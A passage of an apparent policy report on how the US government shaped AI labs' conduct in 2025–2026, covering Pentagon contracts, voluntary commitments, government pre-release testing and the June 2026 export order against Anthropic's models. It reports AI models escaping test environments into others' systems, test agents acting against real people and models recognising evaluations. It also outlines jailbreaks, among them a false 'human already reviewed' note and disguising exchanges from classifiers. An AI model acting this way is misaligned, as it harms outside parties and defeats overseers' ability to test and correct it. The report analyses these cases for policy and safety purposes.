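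| xAI | All lawful uses | No limit made public | No limit made public |

OpenAI's weapons clause follows the law and Pentagon policy, so it would loosen if the department changed that policy. Its surveillance clause, which the company strengthened within days after public criticism, goes further by also covering the deliberate tracking of Americans with data bought from brokers. Google's agreement reportedly gives the company no right to veto lawful military decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

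OpenAI said that it would rely on technical control as well as contract terms, by running its models in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems and involving staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." He was writing about a rival that had just taken the work his company lost. Outsiders cannot check either account because most of the contract is secret.

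It is also uncertain how much the pressure on Anthropic changed the other labs. Before the January 2026 instruction, OpenAI had already removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies, in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The labs may have signed partly because they saw what happened to Anthropic, but they were already moving toward military work.

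### Terms for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies are also getting new AI contract terms. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies in a memo to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. This carried out a July 2025 order by Trump against what he called "woke AI." Suppliers must provide documents such as the model's acceptable use policy and a summary of how it was trained and evaluated. Agencies could learn something about a model's risks from these documents, but the memo is mainly about political bias.

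The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, went further in a draft clause published in March 2026. The clause would give the government a license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and would prohibit the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove limits from a contract, but the GSA draft could also apply to refusals that a lab has trained into the model. Some of these refusals protect against serious misuse, such as making a biological weapon, and the government would presumably want to keep them. But a model cannot reliably distinguish a government biologist from someone who has stolen the biologist's password. A lab that wanted to comply would have to decide which safeguards were "discretionary," and might weaken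 some that officials never meant to remove.

### Who decides what the model may do

The military's case rests on reliability, because soldiers who plan around a tool need to know it will work when they need it and can't consult the supplier about each difficult case. Elected leaders and their appointees, not company executives, answer for the conduct of war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). One lab's limit could also affect many weapons and software systems if their makers all use its model.

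But a supplier often knows better than the buyer what its product cannot do safely. When an aircraft maker certifies a plane only up to a certain speed, the air force still commands its own operations. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on these grounds, saying that its current models would make mistakes. Its objection to surveillance was more political, since Claude might do that job quite well. A company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks is wrong, but it has less special knowledge about what the law should allow.

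NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Keeping or dropping the limits would therefore have made little difference to either side in the near term. They were mainly arguing over who would decide about these uses later, when the models are better and the temptation to use them is greater.

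Both positions allow the Pentagon to end the contract and buy elsewhere. Lin said it could do so, and Amodei had offered to help. The government replied that ending the contract would not keep Claude out of products made by its other contractors. Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors, and that nothing in the official record explained why those rules were inadequate. The designation is hard to justify on reliability grounds if a simpler exclusion would have protected the same systems.

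### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Pentagon's position as a customer changed what a lab was willing to allow. Anthropic had wanted to keep its restrictions on military use, but it agreed to drop most of them after the department told it to remove them. That is better evidence of influence than most of the safety measures for which governments take credit, though here the influence led to fewer restrictions. The company kept the last two despite a threat worth billions of dollars, but the department could turn to other suppliers with looser terms.

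Before each new Claude model enters operational military use, cloud providers and the department run security tests and try it on tasks like those it will perform. These tests can reveal that a model is unreliable or open to attack, but they cover only the version the military buys.

A later administration could use the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 for other aims. If officials may exclude a supplier because of what its product does, regardless of motive, they might exclude a lab whose models evade their operators' control, or threaten to exclude it unless it tests them properly.

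For now, the dispute gives labs a reason to say less about risks. Amodei told the military that Claude was not fit for a particular use, a warning that a government concerned about safety would want to hear. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working in AI argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. An industry source quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* described a similar worry among contractors, that they could lose work over their public positions however well they performed.

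The Pentagon has also made it harder for labs to refuse its terms. Michael said in May that it would never again depend on a single AI supplier. With several labs on its classified networks, the department can replace one that insists on limits more easily than it could replace Anthropic in February. It could also drop a lab that skipped safety tests, but in the January instruction it sought only the right to any lawful use.

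## Voluntary promises and government testing before release

The Pentagon could threaten to take business away from Anthropic, but American officials asking labs for safety measures have usually had no contract to withdraw and no law to enforce. They collected written promises in 2023 and 2026, and since 2024 they have tested models that the labs chose to hand over.

### The 2023 promises and how companies kept them

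In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behavior, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people identify AI-made images and sound, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to use AI against problems such as cancer. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept these promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

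Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

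| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The 16 companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their promises. They did best where a promise suited their business or did not apply to them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-made images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce images or sound.

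They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies got no points at all. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its own counts. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

A company may have kept its promise and still scored low. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a lab that describes its defenses in detail also helps thieves. Some high scores may reflect what companies would have done without promising. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that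 future signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies did because of the commitments.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration got its own promises on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

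Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that models had reached external systems during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

The accord calls for four layers of control. Suppose, for example, that a model under test finds a way out of its test environment. In the first layer, the lab's own monitoring should detect this and stop it. In the second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone has closed the hole. In the third, an independent outside auditor checks both the monitoring and the internal team. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board hears from all of these people and makes sure the repair happens.

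A company that skips a layer faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding an outside auditor and making specific people responsible for fixing problems. But the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the government or the public, and the companies had yet to agree on the standards an auditor would apply. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, also signed the same terms as OpenAI, although Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for setting the same requirements for very different companies.

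Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues had earlier objected that voluntary promises in general can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

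On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company's own staff had seen the danger, and the problem was not a lack of monitoring. The board committee is meant to deal with executives who dismiss such warnings. But OpenAI's board had set up a safety committee in 2024, so having one evidently doesn't guarantee that warnings are acted on.

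There is no public account of which layers each of the six companies has set up since September. Even if a lab announced an outside audit, it would be hard to attribute the audit to the accord, because outside testers were already examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024, and both companies had their own reasons to do more after the summer's incidents.

### How a model goes through government testing

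Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing information with the government. The two companies earned it by signing agreements in August 2024 that let the US AI Safety Institute, the testing center later renamed CAISI, examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and that other frontier labs had not signed.

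The Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to match its priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses CAISI. Meta was not among the labs named.

Suppose that one of these labs has nearly finished a model. It gives CAISI access to the version it plans to release, and often to another version with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers need both because a low score on hacking tasks could mean that the model is bad at hacking, or that it is good at hacking but usually refuses. If the planned version completes 3 of 100 tasks and the version without safeguards completes 60, testers know that only the safeguards keep attackers from using the model to hack, and that they should spend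 their time trying to break those safeguards.

The testers focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests take place on classified systems, where officials can use secret weapons knowledge that a lab's own staff don't have. CAISI then tells the lab what it found, and the lab decides what to change and when to release the model.

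By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That count measures how much testing CAISI did. NIST's announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example of a flaw that a lab fixed.

### Flaws that testers found and labs repaired

The best examples come from the labs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI had given CAISI early access, but the testers found the flaws after the product's release in July. They first thought OpenAI's other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could let an outsider control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites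 where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including versions of the models without safeguards and details of how the defenses worked. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Before the release of GPT-5 that August, it found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said at launch that it was still patching it, so the test did not delay the release.

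Anthropic described similar work with both governments in the same month. It uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. Government testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also built a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic said it responded to the second attack by restructuring its safeguards, not just blocking that one method. It did not say how long the restructuring took.

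These cases are better evidence of government influence than any of the written promises. In each one, the government found a specific flaw that the lab had missed, and the lab then changed its product. Officials didn't need to threaten the lab, because it also wanted the flaw fixed. In the inequality d × p × L > C, C was close to zero or negative, because a public break-in would have cost the lab more than the repair.

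All three accounts come from the labs, which could choose what to publicize. We can't tell from them what a lab would do if testers found a danger that took three months to fix, or that nobody knew how to fix.

### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which made the White House more interested in early access. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, 2026, but held off because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation."

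The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision about each model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

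A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners," such as companies that run power grids. The partners can then use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the model is released to the public. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

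All of this is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order gives the government no power to stop a launch. President Biden's October 2023 order, which Trump canceled on taking office, required developers of very large models to notify the government and share their safety test results, but did not ask them to hand over the models. Trump's order asks for the models themselves, but developers can decline.

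Breaking Defense (2026) adds that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. In practice, the agency can test any model on the market, but it can test a model before release only if it can get access to it.

The order covers only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall outside it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

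On August 3 an official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details of the framework's contents. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a lab could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for withholding which labs have agreed to take part, or how long the reviews last, is weaker.

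The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models." VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Labs may also hesitate to refuse a review because the government made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after Trump signed the order. But VandeHei does not name the rejected models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews made the models safer or only delayed them.

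### Labs decide what testers see

A voluntary system covers only the labs that join it and the models they share. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find a model's dangers. A participating lab can still hand over a model late or change it after the tests.

The usual argument for keeping testing voluntary is that labs have cooperated well without compulsion. They have given testers models without safeguards and explained their defenses to the people trying to break them. An unwilling lab could comply with a testing law and share much less. Testers learn the most when a lab's engineers answer their questions, and a law can't easily make the engineers helpful. This argument is fair while tests demand little of the lab and rarely delay anything, but it is weaker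 when a lab is about to release a valuable product and expects bad results.

Testing before release also misses some risks even when labs cooperate fully. In October 2026 the UK institute wrote that risks were now appearing earlier, during development (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). The models that entered other organizations' systems that summer did so while still being tested. A government that first sees a model a month before its release sees it too late to prevent that kind of accident. The institute said in the same post that it hoped to develop best practices with labs and was not trying to impose requirements on them.

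Government testers can also have accidents. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone far beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work around October 1. If British law had required these tests before any release, labs would have had to wait for the institute or release their models without the tests.

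### Models that recognize a test

An AI model that suspects it is being tested can behave better than it usually does, so the test reveals little about its usual behavior. The AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and reported on it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has the chance not to.

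To see how much this could matter, let b be the share of real tasks in which a model misbehaves, and r the share of tests in which it recognizes the test and behaves well for that reason. Testers will then observe misbehavior at a rate of

(1 − r) × b

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and r is 0.96, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of their tests. They would underestimate its rate of misbehavior by a factor of 25.

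This is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently, so r may be far below 0.96, or even zero if the model would have behaved well anyway. Testers cannot easily find out which is true by running more of the same tests.

This problem affects tests of ability less than tests of conduct. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network. Similarly, a successful jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, concentrates on such dangers, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks." But a model could also recognize a test of ability and deliberately do badly, so a poor result is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a good result is that it has one.

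Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Government testers can do this only if the lab gives them access to the model's internals or does the work for them, so they depend even more on the lab's goodwill.

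Testers also read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, partly to see whether it suspects a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. If models reveal less of their reasoning in future, the 96% figure might fall only because they have stopped writing down their suspicions.

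### Who the testers answer to

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), describes concerns about the center's independence.

Who testers report to matters because their findings can be inconvenient. A White House that wants to stay ahead of China might prefer not to hear that a leading American model needs two more months of work. It might also welcome bad news about a company it is quarreling with, as it was with Anthropic for much of the year. Labs might then share less with CAISI, because they could no longer be sure it would use the information only to improve the model.

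An informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a test result. The center was never very independent, since the president appoints the head of the department it belongs to. That department head, Howard Lutnick, also discussed a government stake in OpenAI during the summer. A direct line to the White House also has an advantage, because a warning about a dangerous model would reach people with the power to act on it. In the inequality, p could rise or fall, depending on what the president wanted.

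CAISI's official tasks are already in tension. The center tests American models for danger, but it must also protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

The UK institute offers a partial remedy, since it tests some of the same models and is independent of the US government. If the two governments disagreed about a model, the lab would know, but the public would find out only if one of the governments published its results.

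### The NSA's request on cryptography

In the second half of 2026 the NSA asked labs for a bigger concession than a bug fix. Encryption protects bank transfers, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the right key. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption. VandeHei reports that these two labs and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers about their unexpectedly fast progress. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

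The NSA asked them to pause this research. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that all three paused. According to these sources, Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement confirming that they had found weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). They said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards, and they promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around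 their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to keep both public and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The statement argues that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It does not mention a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded more accommodating on a podcast the next day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how the work should be done and who should see it.

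If the Reuters account is correct, the pause is a strong example of an informal request changing what labs did. According to the sources, the labs paused because the NSA asked. They lost research time, which frustrated their researchers, and the joint statement suggests that at least two of the labs would have preferred to continue. We can't compare them with labs that received no such request, because nobody knows what Chinese companies have been doing in this field.

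Several things made it easier for the labs to comply. They do not sell code-breaking, so a pause costs them little revenue. All three main American competitors received the same request, which reduced each lab's risk of falling behind the others. Their leaders could also see that a leaked method might endanger banks and hospitals. And like MITI's guidance in Japan, the request came from an agency with influence over something the companies also needed, the review of their next models.

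The NSA would have trouble checking whether the labs kept their word. It learned of the discoveries because the labs reported them, and a pause in internal research is almost invisible from outside. If reporting a discovery forces a lab to pause its research for months, the lab may be slower to report the next one.

It is also uncertain whether the pause made anyone safer. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and a method that nobody has developed cannot be stolen. But a pause also delays the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about. One of the Reuters sources said it had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up

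60 days ÷ 90 days ≈ two-thirds

of the American lead. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and an undisclosed weakness can be useful to it. In this case, though, it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

The NSA is now considering stricter measures. It might require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, get the first look at any significant finding, and make the labs stop customers from using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign, and some could lose access to their own results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research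 instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The NSA's interest in clearances suggests that it does not expect the labs to keep pausing merely because it asked.

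## Orders that stop or restrict a release

The NSA could only ask labs to pause their cryptography research, but the Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before exporting something. A company that disobeys risks criminal penalties. In June 2026 the department used this power against Anthropic, which took its two newest models offline within hours.

### Eighteen days in June

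Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that would use it for defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

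Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

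The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). These accounts are compatible. Anthropic kept the model online because it thought the jailbreak was minor. But 90 minutes is too short to build and test a repair, so by the afternoon its only real choice was whether to withdraw.

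At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access by about 10 p.m. Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

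Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that the company had come to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26 Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

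### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

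The new classifier also blocks more routine programming work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable gets a million coding requests a day, of which 100 would help an attacker. If the stricter classifier catches five more of these but raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 2% to 3%, the daily cost is

(0.03 − 0.02) × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests,

or about 2,000 for each harmful one it stops. That is a good trade if the five requests could bring down a power grid, and a bad one if any cheap model would have answered them.

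Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These three promises appear in Lutnick's letter of June 30, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials wider access to important new models and their safeguards before release, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research. The company had been sharing models with government testers since 2024, so only the expansion can count as a result of the order.

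The order made Anthropic stop selling its best public model for 18 days. Anthropic had wanted to keep the model online and acted only after the government threatened penalties. Competitors that received no such letter kept selling their models. No measure in Japan, South Korea or US defense purchasing stopped a product this quickly.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks described the flaw as one that could make a cyberweapon usable, but Anthropic's tests suggest otherwise. Amazon's technique had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

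Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

After the dispute, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The current proposal measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the last, since it consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.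 An official who knew only that ordinary requests could get past the safeguards might reasonably have been alarmed.

Officials may have had other reasons to act. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If such access was the main worry, a new classifier on Fable did little to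 address it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." The government has not published that evaluation. On the public evidence, Amazon's technique gave attackers very little help, so blocking it probably made the public only slightly safer. Whether a model this good at hacking should have been on general release at all is a separate question. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

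### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department usually publishes its rules, but it can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for a named export and takes effect at once. It has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

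Suppose an engineer with an Indian passport, working in Texas on a temporary visa, asks Fable to check some code. This would be an export only if the model is a controlled technology and letting the engineer use it counts as "releasing" that technology. The rules treat a release to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's own country, called a deemed export. If both conditions were met, Anthropic would need a license to respond.

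The second step is the weakest. The engineer sees an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's own rules do not count "potential access" to a technology as a release. The rules on deemed exports also leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

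The government has two plausible replies. First, foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access may give away part of the technology. Second, the answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. But this second reply would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from safe ones, which the two sides disputed.

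The letter's reach is also hard to explain, because one of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets for such controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that no interagency review took place and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

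Critics also asked why only Anthropic received a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting the company after its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, though Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This would justify treating Mythos-class models differently if the danger lay in their overall ability, but much weaker models could match the results of the jailbreak that set off the order.

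Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the legal theory unsettled. Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. The supply chain risk case supports this, since Anthropic was still fighting that designation nine months after it began. The government can therefore get what it wants from a legally doubtful order if the company can't wait for a court to rule.

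Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. Anthropic had done most of what the president asked for in his June 2 order on voluntary testing, by giving officials early access and notice of the release. A lab that gets shut down despite cooperating has less reason to cooperate next time, though it also has more reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

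### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. According to The Information, Altman told employees the same day that OpenAI would limit the release because the government had asked it to.

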